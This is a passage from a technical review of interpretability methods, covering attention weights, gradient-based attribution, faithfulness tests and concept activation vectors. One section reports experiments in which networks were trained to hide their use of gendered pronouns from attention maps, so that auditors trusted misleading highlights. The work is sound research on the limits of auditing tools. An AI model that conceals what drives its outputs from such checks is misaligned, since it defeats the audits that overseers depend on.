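Under this constraint, the trained adversary's weights diverged less for a given change in predictions than those from the separate searches. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the separate searches had considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can be manipulated. But the adversary's weights still diverged a lot, reaching an average divergence of more than 0.4 on all four tasks with F1 scores about as good as the original's. On IMDb, the divergence reached 0.615, not far from the maximum of 0.69, and the F1 score was still 0.905. The diabetes task was the only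 one where a similar divergence clearly reduced the score, to 0.690.

The ordinary variation between training runs makes some of these numbers less striking. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the models produced similar attention weights for the same sentences, but for patients without diabetes the weights varied widely even without an adversary.

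The adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network on every task except anemia, where they were also closer to the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversarial weights are not equally good explanations. The test only measures whether the weights pick out informative words, so it supports that conclusion less than it seems to. The IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the original model while attending to uninformative words, which suggests that its LSTM had moved the information elsewhere before the attention layer. An explanation of that model based on its attention weights would be misleading.

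Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and say this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation of a model. They also accept that most of their own curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they argue that trained attention still learns something meaningful about the words, and that whether this counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined.

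### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They examined only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the output. They set chosen weights to zero in a trained network, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The networks sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings on a five- or ten-point scale.

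One group of networks applied the final attention layer to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. In about 8–12% of documents, the predicted class changed only when the sentence with the largest weight was removed. In 84–90%, neither removal changed it, even though most documents had no more than about ten sentences. This is partly because a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

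Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, starting with the largest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. Removing items in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight often took fewer. In every network whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The attention order still usually needed fewer removals than a random order.

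The encoder again made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder, the predicted class often changed only after most of the items were removed. An encoder that combined each word with two neighbours on either side needed far fewer removals, and networks with no encoder needed fewer still. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This result, from a different kind of test, agrees with the correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their simple encoder.

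Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altering attention weights from outside the network applies here too, since a trained network might never give zero weight to its most important sentence. Rescaling the other weights keeps the average vector from becoming unnaturally small, but the new average may still be unusual. The results also cover only text classification with a single set of weights in the final attention layer.

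### Networks trained to hide what they use

The objection does not apply to a network that computes misleading weights itself. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained such networks by penalising attention to words chosen in advance, such as "she" and "Mr". In one task, the label of a Wikipedia biography depended entirely on its gendered pronouns. A version of BERT classified at most 72.8% of the biographies correctly when the pronouns were hidden. With the pronouns visible and the penalty applied, it classified 99.9% correctly, so it must have been using them. Yet they received less than 0.001% of the attention on average, compared with 80.8% in the model trained without the penalty.

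Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways a model can use pronouns while giving them little attention weight. An LSTM can copy information about a pronoun into the vectors of neighbouring words. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, the LSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. A model without an encoder can't copy information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned pronoun vectors with much larger norms, so even a tiny weight made a large contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the same gap between weight and contribution in models not trained to mislead.

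In a small study, three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced a network's choice between "physician" and "surgeon". They suspected it had in 66% of cases when the highlights showed ordinary attention, and in none when they showed the manipulated attention. Both networks were about 96% accurate and relied on gender for part of that accuracy. The students rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. They gave only 1.00 to the weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, which usually put all the attention on one uninformative word.

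These experiments show that a developer can produce misleadingly reassuring attention maps, a serious problem for anyone using them to audit a model. They do not show that ordinary training produces such concealment, and the manipulation sometimes reduces performance. The LSTM lost much of its accuracy on a sentiment task when the penalty steered its attention away from the film review itself. In English–German translation, reducing the attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% barely affected quality (the BLEU score, where higher is better, fell from 24.4 to 23.7), but reducing it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6.

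Attention in general matters more in translation than in text classification. With equal weights, the same translation system scored only 18.5. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that equal weights made no substantial difference to text classification and argued that conclusions from such experiments might not apply to inference or translation. Jain and Wallace tested inference and question answering, but not translation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights had much more effect on the CNN questions than on most classification tasks. Yet the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the CNN questions was only 0.20, so attention weights can affect an answer even when gradients indicate that different words matter.

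### The only explanation, a possible one or a faithful one

Jain and Wallace assumed that an attention map could explain a prediction only if very different maps would have led to a different prediction. Attention often fails that test, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't deny it. But the test may be too strict. If a review contains two damning sentences and either would be enough for a negative score, there are two good explanations, and giving only one is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight both sentences, but they accept that others may find one sufficient.

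It is much easier to show that attention gives a possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions under which an explanation need only be a plausible reconstruction of how a decision came about. Under those definitions, rival maps are no objection, and researchers would evaluate a map by asking people whether they find it plausible, which neither paper did. The students trusted the manipulated highlights, which shows that a favourable answer would reveal little about the model.

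Whether attention faithfully explains a prediction depends on the network and the task. It was more reliable in networks that kept each word's information separate, and on tasks where a few words determine the answer. It was unreliable after a recurrent encoder had mixed information from different words. Nobody in the dispute found a way to tell from the attention weights alone whether they are faithful.

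Attention weights can accurately describe the attention layer and still highlight the wrong part of the input. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial inputs from nine segments, only one of which determined the correct class. Some of the simple attention models they trained were 100% accurate but gave the largest weight to the right segment only about 67% of the time. One model favoured the relevant segment for two of the three classes and background segments for the third. The weighted average of the segments still differed between classes, so the classifier could distinguish them. The weights correctly showed what went into the average, but someone who took them as evidence for the class might conclude, for example, that a patch of sky made the network predict "dog".

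### The case for input saliency

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that participants in the dispute had overlooked simpler options, such as gradient methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and leaving words out. The participants mostly wanted to know which input words mattered to a prediction, usually for a developer who needed a faithful answer, and these methods address exactly that question. They usually take account of the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe only one step. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

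Convenience is also a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes little compute and one line of code. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did, even in translation, where people first read attention as an explanation.

The argument is persuasive about which tool fits the question, but it doesn't establish that saliency gives the right answer. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge the faults of saliency methods, and add that one score per word can explain a deep network only in a very narrow sense. They also accept attention for other purposes. Studying what attention heads do is a legitimate aim, and attention trained with human guidance has helped people complete a task faster. Others have tried to make the weights more faithful. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example,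 trained an LSTM to keep its word vectors more distinct. Removing the words with the most attention then changed its decisions more easily.

### Intervening on attention in transformers

Most of the dispute concerned models with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, so its results may not carry over to transformers, which have many heads and layers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, report that by the middle layers a position's vector has lost much of its similarity to the word that started there. When they shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores, the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no effect sizes for these tests, but saliency maps have a similar problem, since some can look sensible even for a network with random weights.

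Researchers can test a head more directly by removing it, usually by setting its output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews such experiments. In one by Voita and colleagues (2019), removing 79% of a translation model's heads lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. But particular heads can matter a great deal. Basile and colleagues (2025) identified 32 heads associated with toxic language, and suppressing them reduced toxic output by 34–51%, far more than suppressing random heads did.

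Such results show that a head contributes to some behaviour, but not that its attention map explains that behaviour, because removing a head removes both the attention weights and the content they selected. A small effect is also hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng note that backup heads may become active only when another head is missing, and that setting a head's output to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset reduces this second problem but doesn't eliminate it.

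Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights without removing any heads. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every head and layer. These tokens seemed to help models keep track of earlier text, so more attention to them might have helped further. At the strongest setting, they received 16–24% more attention. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on a measure of how well each model retained earlier context.

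| Model | Parameters | Effect of shifting attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | No significant improvement; 0.3 at best |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | +2.8 at a distance of 15 tokens, −1.5 at 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | Down by as much as 5.0, in only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. This fits their finding that inserting commas between clauses harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did. But a 16–24% rise in attention is modest, and they confirmed it only for words five tokens away, although they measured the effects at distances up to about 90. A larger or more selective shift might have had more effect.

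Their comparison between models is less convincing. When tested on recalling a name from 80 tokens earlier, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya present this as the opposite of what attention would predict. But average attention had fallen by 81.7% in OPT-1.3B and 89.7% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the model that kept more attention on distant text recalled it better. Two models are too few to settle the matter.

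Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, examined why the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt has forbidden. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures, but also in 92.6% of the cases in which it avoided the word. The overall pattern therefore can't explain the failures, although the failures alone might suggest that the instruction had only reminded the model of the word. Averaging over all heads may hide a few that do distinguish the two outcomes.

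Rana then ran the prompts with and without the prohibition and swapped activations between the two runs at the position where the answer begins. Replacing one layer's attention output changed the probability of the forbidden word by at most 0.10. Replacing the whole vector at that position, which combines the results of all the layers up to that point, changed it by up to 0.38. Attention in several layers together could still have a larger effect, and attention at earlier positions may have carried the instruction forward. The first version of the paper had not reported how often the attention pattern occurred when the model obeyed, so readers could easily have mistaken the pattern for a cause of failure.

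## Gradients and attention combined and compared

An attention weight shows how much of one position's content a head passed to another, but not whether the output depended on that content. The gradient of a logit with respect to the weight estimates how the logit would change if the weight were slightly larger. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing items in order of this gradient often changed the predicted class after fewer removals than removing them in order of attention. Several methods for transformers therefore use both attention weights and their gradients.

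### Attention times its gradient

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply each attention weight in BERT by the positive part of its gradient and add up the results for each word:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l,m,j} A^{lm}_{ji}\,\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{lm}_{ji}}\Big)$$

Here $A^{lm}_{ji}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$ in head $m$ of layer $l$, and the sum covers all $L$ layers, $M$ heads and $N$ positions. Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with gradients of 0.1, 2 and −3. Their scores are 0.07, 0.4 and 0, so the second word has the highest score although it received much less attention than the first.

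Barkan and colleagues drop negative gradients because BERT has many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients, and together these can cancel the few large positive terms. For example, a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5 contributes 0.3, but forty weights of 0.01 with gradients of −1 contribute a total of −0.4. Without negative gradients, however, the map can't show evidence against a class.

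They tested the scores with two tests that are now common for text. A sufficiency test keeps only the highest-scored words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A comprehensiveness test removes those words and checks whether the prediction weakens. A map that highlights only one of two equally negative sentences in a review can pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test.

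The table shows BERT's F1 score in the sufficiency test, with 20% of the words kept for AG News (news topics) and 30% for IMDb (film reviews).

| Words ranked by | AG News | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient of attention | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Positive part of the gradient | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| No words removed | 0.942 | 0.957 |

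Multiplying attention by its gradient did worse than attention alone. Nearly all the improvement came from discarding negative gradients, and attention then added 0.01 or less. Grad-SAM also had the best comprehensiveness on every task but AG News, one of the four. Masking Grad-SAM's top words on AG News lowered accuracy by 14.0 points, compared with 17.7 for words ranked by the attention of BERT's classification token, the position from which BERT makes its prediction.

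*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025), which also combines attention with concept vectors, relates the product of attention and gradient to a first-order approximation of the logit around attention weights of zero. Grad-SAM therefore does for attention weights roughly what gradient × input does for pixels, and it has the same problem where the logit is flat. The softmax adds another problem, because a head can attend more to one word only by attending less to others. If the attention weights on two words both have a gradient of 2, moving a little attention from one word to the other barely changes the logit, yet Grad-SAM gives more credit to the word that had the larger weight.

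### Relevance across layers

Grad-SAM adds up weights from every layer as if each position still represented its original word. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, instead multiply the layers together, as attention rollout does. They use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to give every attention weight a relevance $R$, and multiply this by the gradient for the chosen class:

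$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max\big(0,\ \nabla A^{lm} \odot R^{lm}\big), \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(L)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(1)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The row of $C$ for the classification token gives the map. Rollout uses $A$ in place of the product inside the brackets. The gradient makes the map depend on the class, so a photograph of two animals can yield a different map for each animal.

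Residual connections made the relevance hard to compute. Suppose a residual connection adds 148 and −147 to get 1, and the sum has a relevance of 1. Dividing that relevance in proportion to the inputs gives them relevances of 148 and −147. These still add up to 1, but such large values soon outweigh all the others. Chefer and colleagues rescale them so that neither input's total relevance exceeds the relevance being divided.

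Chefer and colleagues erased pixels from ImageNet images, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured a vision transformer's average accuracy as the pixels disappeared. Lower accuracy is better, and it was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 24.0% with the last layer's raw attention. Using attention weights in place of the gradient raised their figure only to 18.2%, and using just the last layer raised it to 18.0%. Their maps also matched object outlines better than rollout's did. This is weaker evidence, because a network may recognise an object from a small part of it, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether a good map should cover the whole object.

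### Rules for attention layers

Early versions of LRP for transformers were incomplete. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward networks. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the operations that had caused most trouble:

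- **Products of attention weights and values.** Each product receives its share as in basic LRP, and the weight and the value then get half each. If two products receive 8 and −2, the first weight and its value get 4 each, and the second pair −1 each.
- **Softmax.** A score $x_i$ that produced the weight $s_i$ receives $x_i\,(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j)$. Some relevance disappears here, which Achtibat and colleagues defend on the ground that a softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero.
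- **Normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged. A linear approximation at the input would assign about 99% of it to a constant term and leave almost nothing for the words.

Producing one explanation takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by removing inputs in order from least to most relevant, then in reverse, and measuring the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better.

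| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDb | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout with attention × gradient | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The fifth row shows a later, simpler method by Chefer and colleagues that drops the relevance and uses the same product as Grad-SAM. It did far better than rollout, particularly on Wikipedia text. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP's large lead over CP-LRP on images comes mostly from a noise-reducing rule that Achtibat and colleagues used in the vision transformer's linear layers, rather than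 from how it handles attention. When they applied the same rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06.

AttnLRP also scores individual neurons. When the small language model Phi-1.5 wrote "Arctic" to complete a sentence about where ice bears live, one of the neurons AttnLRP scored as most relevant responded to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much the cold neuron mattered by itself.

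*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ to show that the shares from the equal split depend on how the multiplications are grouped. If a network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The rule therefore violates implementation invariance, although setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 under either grouping. In a standard transformer, a softmax separates the two multiplications, so one can't regroup them this way.

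They also compared both methods on BERT, and which one did better depended on the test. On short film reviews, CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the effect of leaving out each word, and AttnLRP's had 0.22. But AttnLRP did slightly better when words were removed cumulatively, with 0.83 against 0.79. Leaving-one-out scores reached only 0.78 in the cumulative test, and on longer reviews they did less than half as well as either LRP method. The effect of removing a single word evidently predicts the effect of removing many poorly, so agreement with it can't show which method is more faithful.

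Sarpong and Commey describe rollout and relevance propagation as the two standard attribution methods for transformers. People have also begun to use AttnLRP for more than explanation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to score tokens while a model generates text, to reduce false statements.

### Grad-ELLM for text generators

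A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, so an explanation has to say which token it concerns. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose Grad-ELLM, which explains the logit $\ell_t$ of the next token. In each layer it scores input token $i$ as

$$H_i = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i\, w\cdot v_i\big), \qquad w = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_t}$$

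where $v_i$ is the token's value vector, $o_t$ is the attention output at the last position, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the last position's query matches the token's key. Unlike vector length, the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, $w \cdot v_i$ takes account of direction.

For a single head, Huang and Chan's method is close to Grad-SAM. The output $o_t$ is the sum of the weighted value vectors, so by the chain rule $w \cdot v_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weight on token $i$. If $\lambda_i$ were the actual attention weight, $H_i$ would be that weight times the positive part of this gradient. But Huang and Chan compute $\lambda_i$ by rescaling the matching scores to between 0 and 1 instead of applying the softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This spreads the map over more tokens, but the network used the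 softmax weights to compute its output.

Grad-ELLM takes about 0.3 seconds to explain a film review on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Integrated gradients takes 6.5 seconds, and a method that blanks out tokens one at a time takes 45 seconds.

### How much text remains

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests both run the model on text with words removed. A review cut to two words may become "gorgeous seductive", which is unlike almost anything in the training data. If the prediction changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may handle fragments badly. Hooker and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem in images by retraining the network on altered pictures, but retraining a large language model for every explanation method would take a lot of compute and produce a different model from the one being explained.

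*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the text at its full length. The method compares the probability of the model's response given the original prompt with the average probability of that response across all the words that could fill one position. The average is weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word there, so implausible substitutes count for little. This avoids fragments, but it measures one word at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice.

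Another approach removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. The soft sufficiency test that Huang and Chan started from has an 80% chance of keeping a token with a score of 0.8, and otherwise replaces the token's vector with zeros. The soft comprehensiveness test reverses the probabilities. Both tests measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.

However, a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more text. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM 62 and integrated gradients 18. Random scores achieved a sufficiency of 0.132, well above the 0.089 of integrated gradients, simply because they kept more of the review.

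Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 keep half the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which keeps about a third and leaves the order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

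With this correction, Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness of the eight methods and the random control on both Llama and Mistral, over three classification and two text-generation datasets. Its lead on Mistral was tiny, at 0.520 against 0.517 for DeepLIFT. On Llama it scored 0.919 against 0.887, but that lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Without BoolQ, raw attention averages 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. The BoolQ scores are also odd. Even random removal scored 1.89, which means that blanking out part of the input moved Llama's predictions almost twice as far as blanking out all of it. The correction controls the amount of text, but the text that remains can still look unnatural.

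Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because Huang and Chan chose the best-scoring number of layers for it to combine on each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. No method clearly won on sufficiency, and Grad-ELLM scored worse than most of the gradient methods. The methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs context or because the top words are in the wrong order.

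### Comparing explanations with random words

If removing almost any words disrupts a prediction, an explanation should at least do better than words chosen at random. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built this comparison into their test. They studied seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb), inference between sentences (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). For each of up to 500 texts per task, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

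$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. They then repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if the rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

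They either deleted the other words or used retrieval infill, which replaces them with words from other texts so the text keeps its length. The replacements exclude words that point to a particular answer.

In the worked example, a model classifies "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The attention map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

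| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the prediction kept | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |
| Verdict in *ICE* | Faithful | Weakly faithful |

The verdict on the same two words therefore depends on the surrounding text. However, the label for infill is inconsistent, because 68% is above the paper's 60% threshold for "faithful", though the drop from 92% is still large. The infilled text isn't natural English either, so neither version shows how the model treats these words in an ordinary sentence.

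Win rates are also hard to interpret for very short texts. Five words form only ten pairs, so 50 random draws would include the highlighted pair about five times. Those draws are ties, which don't count as wins, so even a perfect explanation would average about 90%.

The choice of replacement mattered in the full experiment too. These are win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
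|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The largest gap was 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Changing the replacement moved attention across the 55% line in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. Infill usually gave higher rates on long reviews, probably because deleting 80% of a long review damages it badly. On the shorter texts, deletion gave the higher rate in about two-thirds of cases, but the median difference was only 1.7 points.

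Across the two explanation methods, explanations did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 combinations under deletion. Fourteen of these were gradient explanations and four were attention. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, close to chance, but some were much worse. For a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient for Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" and beat none of the random sets. A conventional sufficiency or comprehensiveness score wouldn't reveal this because it has no random control.

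Attention did better than the gradient on short reviews of films under both replacements. With deletion, it was ahead for all seven models and had an average win rate of 57%, against 47% for the gradient. The two were closer on long reviews.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether the explanations that people would find sensible were the faithful ones. They used the e-SNLI dataset, which includes the words that human annotators marked as reasons. In three models, the overlap between these words and the words the explanations highlighted had no detectable correlation with the win rate, with all correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 texts per model, the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weaker link is possible. The result is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties.

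### What the rankings depend on

A comparison of this kind can rank two explanations for a given model, task, prompt and replacement method, but changing any of these can reverse the order. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beat the gradient by 86.4% to 83.7% when the replacement method was deletion. With infill, attention fell to 42.6%, while the gradient barely changed, at 83.4%.

Prompt wording can matter as much. With the standard prompt for short reviews, GPT-2's win rates were 72.7% for attention and 62.0% for the gradient. With a minimal prompt they were 43.4% and 55.2%, so the advantage on short text disappeared. GPT-2 was also right only 52% of the time with the standard prompt, close to guessing on a two-way task.

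The experiment can't establish that attention methods in general beat gradient methods. It covered the plain gradient and the average attention over all heads and layers, and averaging may hide a few informative heads. For the language models, it didn't include integrated gradients or any method that combines attention with gradients. The win rate also doesn't measure how large the difference from random words was, so an explanation could beat nearly every random set and still preserve only a small part of the prediction.

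The test is more useful for rejecting an explanation. Basu and Chakraborty found a win rate of zero under both deletion and infill for four short reviews in which the gradient had selected words such as "a".

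## Testing a network for a human concept

Gradient and attention methods give scores to pixels, patches or words. Someone who wants to know whether a zebra classifier relies on stripes has to infer this from a map of the scores, and high scores on the animal's flank could equally reflect the outline of its body. Kim and colleagues objected that saliency maps explain only one input at a time, that users can't choose which concept to test, and that pixel values don't correspond to the ideas people use to explain things.

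Kim and colleagues presented an alternative, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2018. It works on a network that is already trained, even if the concept is not one of the network's classes.

### From example pictures to a direction

The user collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures for contrast. The concept set can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one experiment, and concepts in Broden, a widely used collection, have about 50 on average, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer.

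Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. For an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$w \cdot a + b$$

and predicts "striped" if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary, and the vector $w$ is perpendicular to it and points to the striped side. This vector, usually scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector (CAV). The original code trains a linear support vector machine by default. A simpler option is to subtract the average activation of the random pictures from that of the concept pictures, which Wenkmann and Garreau recommend because it is much faster and at least as stable for the same amount of computation.

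The classifier's accuracy on unseen pictures shows whether the layer encodes the concept in a form that a flat boundary can separate. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for colours was high throughout the networks they examined, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. This fits earlier evidence that lower layers detect simple features and higher layers combine them.

A layer can encode a concept that has no effect on the prediction. For example, a classifier might encode whether a photograph was taken outdoors without using this to recognise zebras. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the accuracy of the concept activation vector (CAV) indicates whether the network encodes the concept, and that a separate step has to test whether the network uses it.

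### Counting positive derivatives

To test use, TCAV measures how the class's logit responds to a small push along the CAV. Let $f(x)$ be the activations that image $x$ produces at the chosen layer, and let $h_c$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class $c$. With $v$ as the CAV, the response is the directional derivative

$$D(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_c\big(f(x) + \varepsilon v\big) - h_c\big(f(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_c\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

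The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_c : D(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_c|}$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of images of class $c$. Suppose the layer has only two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Derivative along the CAV | Positive? |
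|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | Yes |
| C | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | No |
| D | (0, 0.1) | 0.08 | Yes |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. Photograph D counts as much as photograph A, although its logit responds less than a seventh as strongly. The score therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 75% of the prediction, or even that they have a large effect on the logit for any one photograph.

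Kim and colleagues counted signs because, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explain, the derivatives have no known scale. A derivative of 0.6 may be large in one layer and small in another. Other versions keep the size. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the derivatives, which gives 0.17 in the example, and compares the result with the average for random images. Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1 that stays close to ½ when the derivative is small:

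$$\text{vote} = \Phi\big(\alpha D(x)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the vote approaches 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 5$, the four votes are about 1.00, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.66, and their average is 0.66. Photograph D now counts for less than photograph A.

### The gradient inside TCAV

TCAV uses a gradient, $\nabla h_c$, although some histories present concept methods as the successors of gradient methods. Saliency maps and TCAV both start a backward pass at the logit. A saliency map continues the pass down to the pixels, whereas TCAV stops at the chosen layer and takes the dot product of the gradient there with the CAV.

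Grad-CAM also computes gradients only as far back as a hidden layer. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe it as replacing the part of the network above that layer with a linear approximation around the image's activations. TCAV relies on the same approximation, but it compares the gradient with a user-defined direction instead of turning the gradient into a map.

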